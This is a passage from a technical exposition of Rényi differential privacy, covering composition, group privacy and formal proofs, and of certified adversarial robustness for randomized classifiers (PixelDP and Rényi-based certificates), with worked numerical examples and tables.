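The remaining integral belongs to f alone and is at most e^{(α−1)ε1}. Hence

≤ e^{(α−1)(ε1+ε2)},

and taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives the result.

Adaptivity does not weaken the guarantee because the bound on g holds for every x, including the one that leads to the most revealing question. Both bounds must be at the same order because α is the exponent of the whole product. If f has a bound at order 10 and g only at order 4, the bound on f also holds at order 4, so the two bounds can be added at that order.

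Bun and Steinke add a matching lower bound: the divergence of the pair is at least that of the first result plus the smallest divergence of the second over all x. When the second divergence is the same for every x, the sum is therefore exact. This is the case for Gaussian noise if the answers on D and D′ always differ by the same amount. With sensitivity 1, n Gaussian steps of scale σ have the curve

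nα/(2σ²) = α/(2(σ/√n)²),

which is the curve of a single step of scale σ/√n. If all n steps answer the same question, the reason is easy to see: an observer can average the answers, and the average has noise σ/√n.

Suppose a hospital publishes 100 counts, each with Gaussian noise of σ = 50. Together they have the same Rényi curve as one count with σ = 5, and Mironov's conversion gives ε = 0.98 for δ = 0.00001. Converting each count to an (ε, δ) pair first and then applying the standard composition theorem gives an ε of about 7.2, with half of δ spread over the counts and half reserved for the theorem. With this second method, the small δ increases ε twice, once when each count is converted and again when the counts are combined.

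The advantage is smaller for mechanisms that satisfy ε-DP. For 100 Laplace steps of scale 10, each with ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a total ε of 10. At δ = 0.00001, the standard composition theorem gives 5.9 and the Laplace mechanism's Rényi curve gives 5.1. Mironov compared such bounds for up to 250 steps of Laplace noise or randomised response, and those from the actual curves were tighter than all those that used only each step's ε. His own general theorem, which uses only that ε, did worse than the standard theorem at its best δ, so the gain comes from knowing the mechanism's curve.

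The sum also works for chains that mix different kinds of noise. The table covers ten Gaussian steps with σ = 10 and ten Laplace steps with scale 10, all with sensitivity 1. The last column is Mironov's conversion at δ = 0.00001.

| Order α | Ten Gaussian steps | Ten Laplace steps | Whole chain | ε after conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.096 | 0.196 | 11.71 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.190 | 0.390 | 4.23 |
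| 8 | 0.40 | 0.357 | 0.757 | 2.40 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.587 | 1.387 | 2.15 |
| 32 | 1.60 | 0.782 | 2.382 | 2.75 |
| ∞ | ∞ | 1.000 | ∞ | none |

The best guarantee on this grid is (2.15, 0.00001)-DP, at order 16. A search over all orders lowers ε only to 2.13, near order 13. Converting the Gaussian steps on their own gives an ε of 1.57, and adding the Laplace steps' ε of 1 brings the total to 2.57. It is therefore better to add the curves first and convert once. Including more steps later only requires adding another column, provided everybody reports the same orders.

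The theorem assumes the analyst fixes ε2 in advance. If the analyst chooses the noise for the second answer after seeing the first, the total privacy bound must assume the least noise they might have chosen. Under the accuracy-first definition of Räisä and colleagues, the analyst may instead add up the bounds actually used and report the total.

### Group privacy

Adjacent datasets differ in one record. To compare datasets that differ in k records, one can change the records one at a time. Under ε-DP, each change multiplies a probability by at most e^ε, so k changes give a guarantee of kε. Under (ε, δ)-DP, the additive term also grows, to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^{(k−1)ε}). With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, this sum exceeds 1 at 23 records, which makes the guarantee trivial. According to Bun and Steinke, this generally happens at a group size on the order of log(1/δ)/ε.

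Rényi bounds have no δ that could grow along the chain, but the bounds don't simply add, because Rényi divergence violates the triangle inequality. For example, for three Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and means 0, 1 and 2, the divergence of order α is α/2 between each adjacent pair and 2α between the first and last, twice the sum of the two adjacent divergences.

A weaker inequality does hold if the links use higher orders than the result. Let R be the intermediate distribution. Mironov writes

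P^α Q^{1−α} = (P^α/R^{α−1/2}) · (R^{α−1/2}/Q^{α−1})

and applies Hölder's inequality with both exponents equal to 2, which gives

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ ((α − 1/2)/(α − 1)) · D_{2α}(P‖R) + D_{2α−1}(R‖Q).

Other pairs of exponents give a whole family of such inequalities. Now suppose the mechanism is (α, ε)-RDP for one change, and use the inequality at order α/2. For two changes it gives

D_{α/2} ≤ ((α − 1)/(α − 2)) · ε + ε.

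If α is at least 4, the first coefficient is at most 1.5, and Mironov rounds the total of 2.5ε up to 3ε. Each doubling of the number of changes halves the order and triples the bound, so for 2^c changes the mechanism satisfies

(α/2^c, 3^c ε)-RDP, provided that α ≥ 2^{c+1}.

The condition keeps the order at 4 or more before each halving, so the final order is at least 2. For eight changes, a bound at order 64 becomes a bound 27 times as large at order 8.

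With Gaussian noise, we can calculate the divergence directly, without a chain. Eight changes move the exact answer by at most 8Δ2, which multiplies the curve by 64. At order α/8, the divergence is then (α/8) · 64Δ2²/(2σ²), or 8ε, compared with 27ε under the general rule. For Laplace noise, the same calculation uses a sensitivity of 8.

Most of the gap comes from the rounding. Using the exact factor (2α − 3)/(α − 2) each time the order α is halved, from 64 down to 8, gives 8.5 instead of 27. The table compares the results for eight changes at order 8, with sensitivity 1.

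| Noise | ε for one change, order 64 | Rule (27ε) | Exact factors (8.5ε) | Direct calculation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian, σ = 20 | 0.080 | 2.16 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Laplace, scale 20 | 0.039 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

For the Laplace noise, the rule gives a looser bound than ε-DP alone. The mechanism satisfies ε-DP with ε = 0.05, so the Rényi divergence after eight changes is at most 0.4 at every order.

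Under zCDP, which keeps the whole curve below the line ρα, the loss for Gaussian noise disappears. Bun and Steinke use a version of the triangle inequality in which the orders depend on the group size:

D_α(P‖Q) ≤ (kα/(kα − 1)) · D_{(kα−1)/(k−1)}(P‖R) + D_{kα}(R‖Q).

Let R lie k − 1 changes from P and one change from Q, and suppose the divergence across k − 1 changes is at most (k − 1)²ρ times the order. The first term is then at most k(k − 1)ρα and the second at most kρα, so the divergence across k changes is at most k²ρα. Gaussian noise attains this bound at every order. Dwork and Rothblum had earlier proved a group bound for their own definition, but it was tight only up to low-order terms. Mironov's rule is thus mainly useful when the divergence bound is available at only a few orders.

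The gap between Mironov's rule and the direct calculation widens as an attacker controls more records. Suppose a training procedure releases one sum with Gaussian noise of σ = 200, and altering a record moves the sum by at most 1. A classifier that depends on the data only through this sum labels a photograph "cat" with probability 0.9 and "dog" with probability 0.1. "Cat" stays the more likely label while the probability of "dog" is below 0.5. After k alterations that probability is at most exp(−(√L − √s)²), where L = log 10 and s = k²/(2σ²). This bound stays below 0.5 for up to 193 altered records. For 2^c alterations, Mironov's rule multiplies the Gaussian curve by 6^c, whereas the direct calculation multiplies it by 4^c. The rule therefore guarantees the label for only up to 32 altered records. With the exact factors, the chain argument guarantees it for up to 128, the largest power of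 two below 193.

Group privacy also covers preprocessing that turns one record into several training examples. If a designer cuts every training photograph into four crops, an attacker who alters one photograph alters four training examples, so the bound must allow for four changes.

Later work includes the group size in the definition. In *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* (2024), a mechanism satisfies (m, α, τ)-Rényi group privacy if the Rényi divergence of order α between its output distributions is at most τ for any two datasets that differ in m records. This divergence is harder to calculate directly when each step uses a random subset of the data. *Unified Mechanism-Specific Amplification by Subsampling and Group Privacy Amplification* (2024) derives group bounds for this case for specific kinds of noise.

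### The formal proofs in Isabelle/HOL

Sato's draft contains machine-checked proofs of post-processing, adaptive composition and the Rényi privacy curve for Gaussian noise in one or more dimensions. The proofs are part of an 18,043-line library for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The draft does not list group privacy among its results, so Mironov's rule for 2^c changes still relies on the pen-and-paper proof.

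Proving composition took more work than the short calculation with integrals suggests. That calculation assumes that, for every x, the second result has a density with respect to one common reference measure. This fails even when the second step just returns the real number x, because each x then gives a distribution concentrated on a different point, and no reference measure of the usual kind covers them all. Sato avoids the problem by dividing the outputs into finitely many groups, proving composition for that finite case, and then showing that the divergence computed on finer and finer groupings approaches the true divergence. Post-processing is the special case in which the second step is the same on both inputs, so ε2 = 0. Earlier work in Lean, another proof assistant, had covered mechanisms with discrete outputs and, separately, the data-processing inequality for general distributions,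 but not composition for general distributions.

The library also includes a bound for private training on random subsets, which Sato describes as rough. He could not formalise the sharper lemma that many analyses use, and he gives a counterexample to his statement of it. In that statement, the mechanism adds separate noise for each selected record, so an empty selection receives no noise. The counterexample does not affect the training method of Abadi and colleagues, which adds noise once per batch, even when the batch is empty.

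## From neighbouring datasets to neighbouring inputs

The proofs of post-processing and composition require only a rule for which inputs count as adjacent, so the inputs need not be datasets. To turn a privacy guarantee into a robustness guarantee, we call two test images adjacent when they are within distance r of each other, and treat the noisy classifier as the mechanism.

Lecuyer and colleagues took this step in 2018 with PixelDP, which uses (ε, δ)-DP. PixelDP adds noise when the network classifies a test image, so it does not protect the privacy of the training data. Conversely, a network trained under differential privacy may still change its prediction when someone slightly alters a test image.

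### PixelDP's condition

A PixelDP network gives every label a random score between 0 and 1 and predicts the label with the highest average score over the noise. The certificate rests on a bound on how far such an average can move. Let s(x) be the random score of one label on image x. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 is the area under its tail probabilities:

E[s(x)] = ∫₀¹ Pr[s(x) > t] dt.

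For an adjacent image x′, (ε, δ)-DP bounds each probability in the integral by e^ε · Pr[s(x′) > t] + δ. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

E[s(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[s(x′)] + δ.

Now let p1 and p2 be the two highest average scores on the original image. If every noisy run casts one vote, these are the label probabilities of the smoothed classifier. After the attack, the leading label still has an average of at least (p1 − δ)/e^ε, and every other label has at most e^ε p2 + δ. The prediction cannot change if the first number is larger than the second, which rearranges to

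p1 > e^{2ε} p2 + (1 + e^ε)δ.

Scores never exceed 1, so the outputs that break the e^ε limit can shift an average score by at most δ. The condition already allows for that shift, so δ is not the probability that the certificate fails. The only uncertainty comes from sampling. Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed about 300 noisy runs to certify an image, which took 42 times as long as a single run. About 25 runs were enough to predict a label without a certificate.

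### A two-label example

Suppose a smoothed classifier has two labels, with p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.1 on some image. The noise is Gaussian with σ = 0.5 on every pixel value, and the attacker can make any change up to a given ℓ2 size. Moving the image by r moves the centre of the noise by r, so the classical formula for Gaussian noise becomes

r = σε/√(2 ln(1.25/δ)), for ε ≤ 1.

We can choose both ε and δ. A larger δ gives a larger radius, so for each ε we take the largest δ that PixelDP's condition permits, which is (0.9 − 0.1e^{2ε})/(1 + e^ε).

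| ε | Largest δ | Radius r |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.237 | 0.137 |
| 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.187 |
| 0.94 | 0.069 | 0.195 |
| 1.00 | 0.043 | 0.193 |

The best choice is ε ≈ 0.94, and the certified radius is about 0.195.

This figure is pessimistic. At r = 0.195, the lower bound on the leading label's probability and the upper bound on the other label's probability meet at 0.325, but two probabilities that add up to 1 cannot both be 0.325. With only two labels, it is enough to keep the upper bound below 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.27. The classical formula also overstates the δ that Gaussian noise needs. For a shift of 0.195 and ε = 0.94, that δ is only about 0.0016, roughly a fortieth of the formula's value. Cohen and colleagues later found the exact radius, which is 0.64 for this example.

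### Noise inside the network

The noise can be added after a later layer instead of to the image. Let g be the layers before the noise, and let Δ be the largest factor by which g can stretch the distance between two images. If the attacker moves the image by r, the output of g moves by at most Δr. With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 2, the radius in the two-label example falls by half, to about 0.098. All layers after the noise are post-processing, as long as no connection bypasses the noise.

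For a linear layer and ℓ2 distances, Δ is the layer's largest singular value, which is easy to compute. For several layers in a row, the product of their stretching factors is an upper bound on Δ, but it gets looser with each added layer. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore recommend adding the noise early.

Training can enlarge the weights before an inner noise layer until the noise is too small to matter, which raises Δ and voids the guarantee. To prevent this in their ℓ2 networks, the researchers adjusted those weights after every training step to keep Δ at or below 1. The proof concerns only prediction, so it doesn't require noise during training, but networks trained without noise had almost no certified accuracy.

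To avoid retraining a large network from scratch for ImageNet, they trained a small autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, with noise after its first layer. They then placed it in front of Google's existing Inception network and fine-tuned the combination.

### Results on five datasets

Lecuyer and colleagues trained networks to satisfy (1.0, 0.05)-DP for ℓ2 changes of size L, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The table gives accuracy without any attack.

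| Dataset | No defence | L = 0.03 | L = 0.1 | L = 0.3 | L = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 77.5% | – | 68.3% | 57.7% | 37.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | 78.6% | 73.4% | 62.4% | 44.3% | 22.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 95.5% | 93.3% | 87.0% | 70.9% | 44.3% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 96.3% | 96.1% | 93.1% | 79.6% | 28.2% |
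| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.2% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 98.2% | 11% |

On ImageNet, the network with L = 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% at radius 0.09, and the one with L = 0.3 had 40% at radius 0.2. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had previously certified a network of that size on ImageNet. But the radii are tiny, since each image has 268,203 pixel values and an ℓ2 change of 0.1 spread evenly across them moves each value by about a twentieth of a brightness level on the 0–255 scale.

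Measured accuracy held up under much larger attacks. Under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.5, the undefended ImageNet network's accuracy fell to 11%, while that of the network with L = 0.1 stayed above 60%. The attack averaged its gradients over 20 draws of the noise so that randomness alone would not weaken it.

PixelDP did poorly against ℓ∞ attacks. An earlier certified defence had reached 91.6% certified accuracy on MNIST at an ℓ∞ size of 0.1. To cover the same changes, an ℓ2 certificate would need a radius of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, about ten times what PixelDP could achieve.

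The researchers also tried replacing the scores with votes, so that each noisy run gave 1 to its top label and 0 to the rest. Certified accuracy rose, because votes push the averages further apart and allow tighter estimates of sampling error, but measured accuracy under attack fell slightly.

### Robustness as a Rényi bound

Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, replaced the (ε, δ) condition with a Rényi bound. They call a randomised classifier M robust at size r if

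D_α(M(x + τ)‖M(x)) ≤ ε for every change τ with ‖τ‖ ≤ r,

except on a share γ of the inputs x. They chose the Rényi divergence because it is easy to compute for common kinds of noise and because it limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event.

When γ = 0, this is Mironov's condition with images in place of datasets. *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Yger and colleagues, 2019) states the equivalence for any input space with a distance, though the privacy condition need hold only for almost all inputs that can occur. The proof is immediate, since both definitions contain the same inequality. Designers of robust classifiers can therefore reuse mechanisms from the privacy literature. The note also suggests that tools for testing robustness could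 help to evaluate privacy.

The main theorem of the first of these papers concerns noise from the exponential family, a broad class of distributions with densities of the form

exp(⟨t(z), θ⟩ + k(z) − u(θ)).

Here θ is a list of parameters, t and k are fixed functions of the noise value z, and u(θ) makes the total probability 1. Suppose an attack moves the layer's output by at most Δ_r. The u(θ) term cancels when we compare the densities before and after, so the log-likelihood ratio is at most

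ε = ‖θ‖ · ω_t(Δ_r) + ω_k(Δ_r),

where ω_t and ω_k are the largest amounts by which t and k can change when z moves by Δ_r. For Laplace noise of scale b on a single number, t(z) = |z| and θ = −1/b, so ε = Δ_r/b, the familiar privacy guarantee.

This bound limits the likelihood ratio at every output, so it holds at every order α and amounts to ε-DP. It cannot cover Gaussian noise, which does not satisfy ε-DP for any ε. Pinot and colleagues therefore treat the Gaussian separately and obtain ε = αΔ_r²/(2σ²), the same linear function of α as in Mironov's work. Outside the Gaussian case, the theorem applies only to noise that already satisfies ε-DP, so it is narrower than "exponential family" suggests.

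They also bound how much accuracy an attacker can remove when the classifier returns the label from a single noisy run. The loss is at most

1 − e^{−ε} · E[e^{−H(M(x))}],

where H is the entropy of the label probabilities, a measure of how evenly they are spread. This bound is weak. In the two-label example e^{−H} is about 0.72, so the formula allows a loss of 28 percentage points even when ε = 0 and the attacker can do nothing. A later paper by Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, adds a simpler bound from the total variation distance. For Gaussian noise the loss is at most 2Φ(r/(2σ)) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. At r = 0.195 this gives 0.155, compared with 0.33 from the entropy formula.

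In the 2019 experiments, an undefended CIFAR-10 network fell from 96% accuracy to 3% under a strong ℓ2 attack. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5, on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, it had 82% accuracy without an attack and 52% under the same attack. With a standard deviation of 0.32, it had 57% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack, compared with 46% for adversarial training. That comparison is shaky because the undefended network kept 38% accuracy under the same type of ℓ∞ attack, which suggests that the attack was weak. Pinot and colleagues also acknowledge that their advantage would shrink if the attacker averaged over many more than 80 noise draws per step.

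The 2021 paper reports a guaranteed accuracy of 45% on CIFAR-10 for ℓ2 changes of size 0.5, which is 0.25 on PixelDP's pixel scale. The total variation bound gives almost the same figure for σ = 0.5 (0.82 − 0.38 = 0.44, or 44%), so the Rényi bound contributes little to the result.

### Where privacy and robustness differ

Differential privacy must hold for every pair of adjacent inputs, whereas a robustness certificate only has to hold around one image. This difference doesn't matter when noise is added directly to the image, because the divergence depends only on how far the attacker moves the image. It can matter when noise is added after an inner layer, because Δ is the most that the layer stretches the distance between any two images, and the layer may stretch distances much less near the image being certified. If a designer can prove that the stretching factor is 0.2 instead of 1 in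 a wide enough region around that image, the certified radius there is five times larger. Using this local factor to choose the noise is dangerous in privacy, because the amount of noise could itself reveal something about the data. A certificate avoids this problem because the noise stays fixed and only the proof uses the local factor.

The output also differs, because a private mechanism publishes a random draw while a smoothed classifier returns a vote over many draws. Publishing 300 draws multiplies the mechanism's Rényi curve by 300, whereas adding draws to the vote only makes the estimate of p1 more accurate. Lecuyer and colleagues point out that their averaged output is not differentially private and does not need to be. With enough draws, an observer could distinguish an image with p1 = 0.90 from an altered one with p1 = 0.88, but the predicted label is the same.

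A majority vote over noisy runs can also stay correct when an attack makes each run less accurate. Suppose "panda" is the correct label in the two-label example. A single noisy run is wrong 10% of the time without an attack. An attack of size 0.195 raises this to at most 25.5%, by the total variation bound, so the majority vote is still "panda". Pinot and colleagues prove that the vote cannot change as long as p1 − p2 is at least twice the total variation distance, which holds in this example up to r ≈ 0.52. They prove a similar condition for the Rényi divergence.

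Neither kind of guarantee makes a classifier accurate. A classifier that ignores the image and picks a label at random satisfies the Rényi condition with ε = 0. On MNIST, the PixelDP network with L = 1.0 was right 11% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only correct predictions. In practice, a large certified radius is also a useful sign that a prediction is correct. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP's predictions with a certified radius above 0.05 were 93.9% accurate and covered more than 60% of the images.

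### Attacks outside the norm ball

Real attackers do not have to stay within a norm ball. For example, a greyscale image might be 224 pixels high, with a black left half and a white right half. Shifting it sideways by one pixel changes 224 values by the full range, an ℓ2 distance of about 15. A viewer would hardly notice, but the change is far outside any radius that PixelDP can certify. Lecuyer and colleagues acknowledge such attacks but exclude them from their analysis.

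The objection applies to the choice of distance, which the formulation by Pinot and colleagues does not fix. For each new distance, the designer has to find noise that makes adjacent inputs hard to tell apart. For sideways shifts, the mechanism can move the image by a random distance drawn from N(0, σ²). An attacker who shifts the image by s pixels moves the centre of that distribution by s, so the divergence is αs²/(2σ²). With σ = 10 pixels, p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.1, PixelDP's condition certifies every shift up to 3.9 pixels, provided shifting loses no information at the image's edges or through rounding.

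Text needs a different kind of noise. Suppose a designer sorts words into groups of five near-synonyms and counts two sentences as adjacent if they differ in one word within a group. The mechanism keeps each word with probability 0.2 and otherwise draws a word at random from its group. The original word then has probability 0.36 and each alternative 0.16, so one substitution in the input changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most 2.25. With the same p1 and p2, PixelDP's condition certifies one substituted word. If the mechanism always draws at random from the group, sentences that differ only by such substitutions have identical output distributions. The certificate then covers any number of substitutions, but the classifier can no longer use differences in meaning within a group. The classifier can be a large language model, because everything after the random substitution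 is post-processing.

An attacker might add or delete connections in a network of accounts. The mechanism can apply randomised response to every pair of accounts, reporting truthfully with probability 0.6 whether they are connected. The pairs receive independent noise, so the Rényi divergences of the altered connections add up. With p1 = 0.9 and p2 = 0.1, the ε-DP bound keeps the second label's probability below 0.5 for up to three altered connections, and Mironov's probability bound at order 2.5 does so for up to six. But this much noise would ruin most networks. Among 100 accounts with 200 real connections, it would delete about 80 of them and add about 1,900 false ones, and few classifiers would still reach p1 = 0.9.

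All of these certificates cover only the changes that the designer specified in advance. The word-substitution certificate, for example, does not cover a spelling mistake or a reordered sentence. If an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt, noise strong enough to hide the change would also hide the prompt's meaning.

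## Certifying a label or an explanation with a Rényi bound

For an image with p1 = 0.9, p2 = 0.1 and Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, PixelDP certifies a radius of about 0.195. The Rényi curve of the same noise gives a much larger radius. Because the network only post-processes the noisy input, an attack of size r changes the distribution of labels by a Rényi divergence of at most αr²/(2σ²) at order α. The next step is to find how large r can be before another label could become the most probable.

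### A radius from probability preservation

Suppose the two labels are "panda", with probability 0.9, and "dog", with probability 0.1. By Mironov's probability preservation inequality, the attack can raise the probability of "dog" to at most

(e^{αr²/(2σ²)} · p2)^{(α−1)/α}.

"Panda" keeps its lead while this is below 0.5. Solving for r gives

r² < (2σ²/α) · [log(1/p2) − (α/(α − 1)) · log 2].

At α = 2 the bracket is 2.303 − 1.386 = 0.916, and r = √(0.25 × 0.916) ≈ 0.479. The best order is about 2.2, where r ≈ 0.484. With more than two labels, the same calculation works for the event "any label other than panda", which has probability 1 − p1.

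This inequality bounds the probability of one event without using its complement. If we apply Mironov's lower bound to "panda" instead, the radius is only 0.36, even though all the probability "panda" loses goes to "dog". A better bound has to use both probabilities.

### The smallest divergence that changes the label

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, calculated how far the label distribution must move before a different label can lead. Let P be the distribution of labels on the original image, and let Q be any distribution with a different most likely label. Their lemma is

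D_α(Q‖P) ≥ −log(1 − p1 − p2 + 2m), where m = [(p1^{1−α} + p2^{1−α})/2]^{1/(1−α)}.

The quantity m is a power mean of p1 and p2. It approaches their geometric mean √(p1p2) as α falls to 1, and it approaches p2 as α grows.

To prove the lemma, we look for the Q that changes the leader at the lowest cost, which means minimising the sum of p_i^{1−α} q_i^α over all labels i. If Q ranks two labels in the opposite order from P, swapping their probabilities makes the sum smaller. The cheapest Q therefore keeps the original order as far as it can and only brings the top two labels level. Lagrange multipliers then give

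q1 = q2 = m/Z and q_i = p_i/Z for every other label, with Z = 1 − p1 − p2 + 2m.

With these values the sum equals Z^{1−α}. Taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 leaves −log Z.

If the noise keeps the divergence below −log Z at even one order, the label cannot change. The certified radius is therefore

r = the maximum over α > 1 of √((2σ²/α) · (−log Z)).

With only two labels, Z = 2m. At α = 1.5, the two powers are 0.9^{−0.5} = 1.054 and 0.1^{−0.5} = 3.162. Their average is 2.108, and raising it to the power −2 gives m = 0.225, so Z = 0.45. The label can change only if the divergence reaches −log 0.45 = 0.799, so r = √((0.5/1.5) × 0.799) = 0.516. The table repeats this calculation at two higher orders and adds the radius from probability preservation at each order.

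| Order α | m | Divergence needed, −log 2m | Radius (Li and colleagues) | Radius (probability preservation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 0.225 | 0.799 | 0.516 | 0.273 |
| 2 | 0.180 | 1.022 | 0.505 | 0.479 |
| 10 | 0.108 | 1.532 | 0.277 | 0.277 |

At order 10, "dog" contributes almost the whole divergence, so ignoring "panda" barely changes the bound, but at order 1.5 "panda" accounts for a quarter of the sum. The Gaussian curve rises in proportion to α, which favors lower orders, and only the bound that counts both labels can take full advantage of them. The best order is just under 1.5, where the radius is still 0.516 to three digits, compared with an exact radius of 0.64.

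In the paper's reviews, published by NeurIPS (2019), a referee asked whether the new certificate was always tighter than PixelDP's. Li and colleagues answered with a simulation that searched for PixelDP's best ε and δ over the possible values of p1 and p2. Their radius was larger throughout, and more than twice as large when p1 and p2 were far apart, which they describe as the usual case.

### Laplace noise and ℓ1 attacks

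The same argument works for other noise once its Rényi curve is known. For Laplace noise of scale λ on every pixel value and an attack of ℓ1 size r, the divergence approaches r/λ as α grows. In the same limit m becomes p2, so the certified radius is

r = −λ · log(1 − p1 + p2).

Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 has λ = 0.354. In the two-label example, r = 0.354 × log 5 ≈ 0.569.

With just two labels, no method that knows only p1 and p2 can improve on this. For example, suppose a classifier returns "dog" whenever the first noisy pixel value exceeds a threshold, which happens 10% of the time. Because the Laplace distribution has an exponential tail, raising that pixel by r multiplies the probability of "dog" by exactly e^{r/λ}. The probability reaches 0.5 when r = λ log 5.

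### Training a network to keep its answer under noise

The certified radius grows as p1 and p2 move apart. In the two-label example, raising p1 from 0.9 to 0.95 increases r from 0.516 to 0.67. Designers can therefore make a network provably more robust by training it to handle random noise, which is much easier than training it to resist adversarial attacks.

Li and colleagues do this with stability training. Each step compares the network's label probabilities on a clean image x with those on a noisy copy x + η, and adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

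−γ · Σ_j P(j|x) · log P(j|x + η),

where j runs over the labels and γ sets the strength of the penalty. If the network gives "panda" a probability of 0.95 on the clean image and 0.60 on the noisy one, the sum (without γ) is 0.53. If the probability on the noisy image is 0.90, the sum falls to 0.22. The penalty costs little because a random copy is enough. Adversarial training has to search for a harmful image at each step.

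Li and colleagues compute the radius from n noisy runs and suggest that n = 1 is enough when the user wants only the label. This is risky because the certificate covers the majority label, not the label from a single run.

On handwritten digits (MNIST) with σ = 0.7, the method correctly classified at least 51% of test images and certified them against every ℓ2 attack smaller than 1.4. The next table compares the method with the leading provable defence of the time, which trains a network against a linear-programming bound on its own output. A cascade is a sequence of such networks. The certificates cover ℓ2 attacks of size 1.58 on MNIST and 0.14 on CIFAR-10.

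| Method | MNIST, certified | MNIST, no attack | CIFAR-10, certified | CIFAR-10, no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear-programming bound, one network | 43.5% | 88.2% | 53.0% | 61.2% |
| Linear-programming bound, cascade | 74.6% | 81.4% | 58.7% | 68.8% |
| Stability training with noise | 69.0% | 98.9% | 65.6% | 80.5% |

The cascade certifies more digits, but it misclassifies almost a fifth of the digits even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the noise method certifies more photographs and misclassifies fewer without an attack. However, its certificates depend on sampling, unlike the linear-programming ones.

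On ImageNet, the certified accuracy was higher than PixelDP's. On the two smaller datasets, it was markedly lower without stability training, so both the training and the Rényi bound contributed to the gain over earlier work.

Li and colleagues also attacked their networks directly. The attacker knew σ and averaged gradients over the noise, as in the PixelDP tests. They compared the results with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that had won a 2018 competition on robust image classifiers. TRADES was slightly more accurate than their networks under small attacks and less accurate under large ones. Measured accuracy was well above certified accuracy, and Li and colleagues left open whether the bound was loose or the attacks were too weak. The exact radius of 0.64 in the two-label example confirms that the bound is loose, which explains at least part of the gap.

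### Estimating p1 and p2

The certifier has only estimates of p1 and p2, and overestimating p1 makes the radius too large. Li and colleagues use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are valid even for small samples because they use exact binomial probabilities. Suppose "panda" wins k of n runs. The 95% lower limit for p1 is the value at which k or more wins would occur with probability 5%. With a smaller p1, that many wins would be even less likely.

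In each case in the next table, 90% of the runs return "panda". There are only two labels, so the upper limit for p2 is one minus the lower limit for p1.

| Noisy runs | Lower limit for p1 | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.836 | 0.392 |
| 1,000 | 0.883 | 0.479 |
| 10,000 | 0.895 | 0.504 |
| No sampling error | 0.900 | 0.516 |

The number of runs also caps the radius. If all 100 runs return "panda", the lower limit for p1 is 0.05^{1/100} ≈ 0.970, and the certified radius is 0.77, the largest possible with 100 runs at σ = 0.5. This helps explain why Li and colleagues found, for every σ, an attack size beyond which certified accuracy dropped to zero.

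With many labels, the certifier needs a lower limit for p1 and an upper limit for p2 that hold at the same time. The Bonferroni correction splits the permitted error between them, for example 2.5% each. Choosing the leading label from the same runs used to estimate its probability also biases the estimate, because a label may lead by chance. To avoid this, the certifier can choose the label from a small batch of runs and estimate its probability from a fresh batch, or split the permitted error among all the labels.

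At 95% confidence, up to 5% of the images that do not qualify for a certificate may receive one. To allow for this, Li and colleagues multiplied their certified accuracy by 0.95, but this correction is too small when the raw figure is below about 51%. If a share T of the images truly qualify, the expected share that receive certificates can be as high as T + 0.05(1 − T). A raw figure of 10% therefore guarantees only a T of about 5.3% on average, while the corrected figure would be 9.5%. Both results in the comparison with the linear-programming defence are above the 51% threshold, where the correction is conservative.

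A much smaller error rate reduces the radius only slightly. For all the certificates in a set of 10,000 images to hold together with 95% confidence, each can have an error probability of at most 0.000005. With 10,000 runs, 9,000 of which return "panda", this reduces the radius from 0.504 to about 0.485.

Sampling error also affects the prediction on an attacked image. The certificate guarantees that "panda" remains the more likely label, but a vote over a finite number of runs can still pick the wrong label if the probabilities are close. In the two-label example, an attack of size 0.516 can raise the probability of "dog" to at most 0.40. At that probability, a single run would be wrong 40% of the time, and a vote over 100 runs would fail to put "panda" ahead about 3% of the time.

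### Rounding errors

The proof treats pixels and noise as real numbers, but a computer stores only a limited number of digits. A noisy pixel can therefore retain traces of its original value that the Gaussian formula does not account for.

On a computer that keeps three significant decimal digits, adding noise of −0.112 to a pixel value of 0.0304 gives −0.0816, which the computer stores exactly. Noise values between −0.130 and −0.100 have only three decimal places, so adding any of them to this pixel gives a sum that ends in 6. If the attacker changes the pixel to 0.0305, the sums end in 5. These two sets of sums don't overlap, so the likelihood ratio is infinite, and so is the Rényi divergence. Binary floating-point numbers have the same weakness in their last bits.

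The certificate is supposed to hold for any base classifier, and someone could build one whose output depends on the last digit of a pixel. For that classifier, p1 might be 0.9 on the original image and far below 0.5 on one that differs by a rounding unit, despite a certified radius of 0.516. An ordinary network is unlikely to respond to such a small change.

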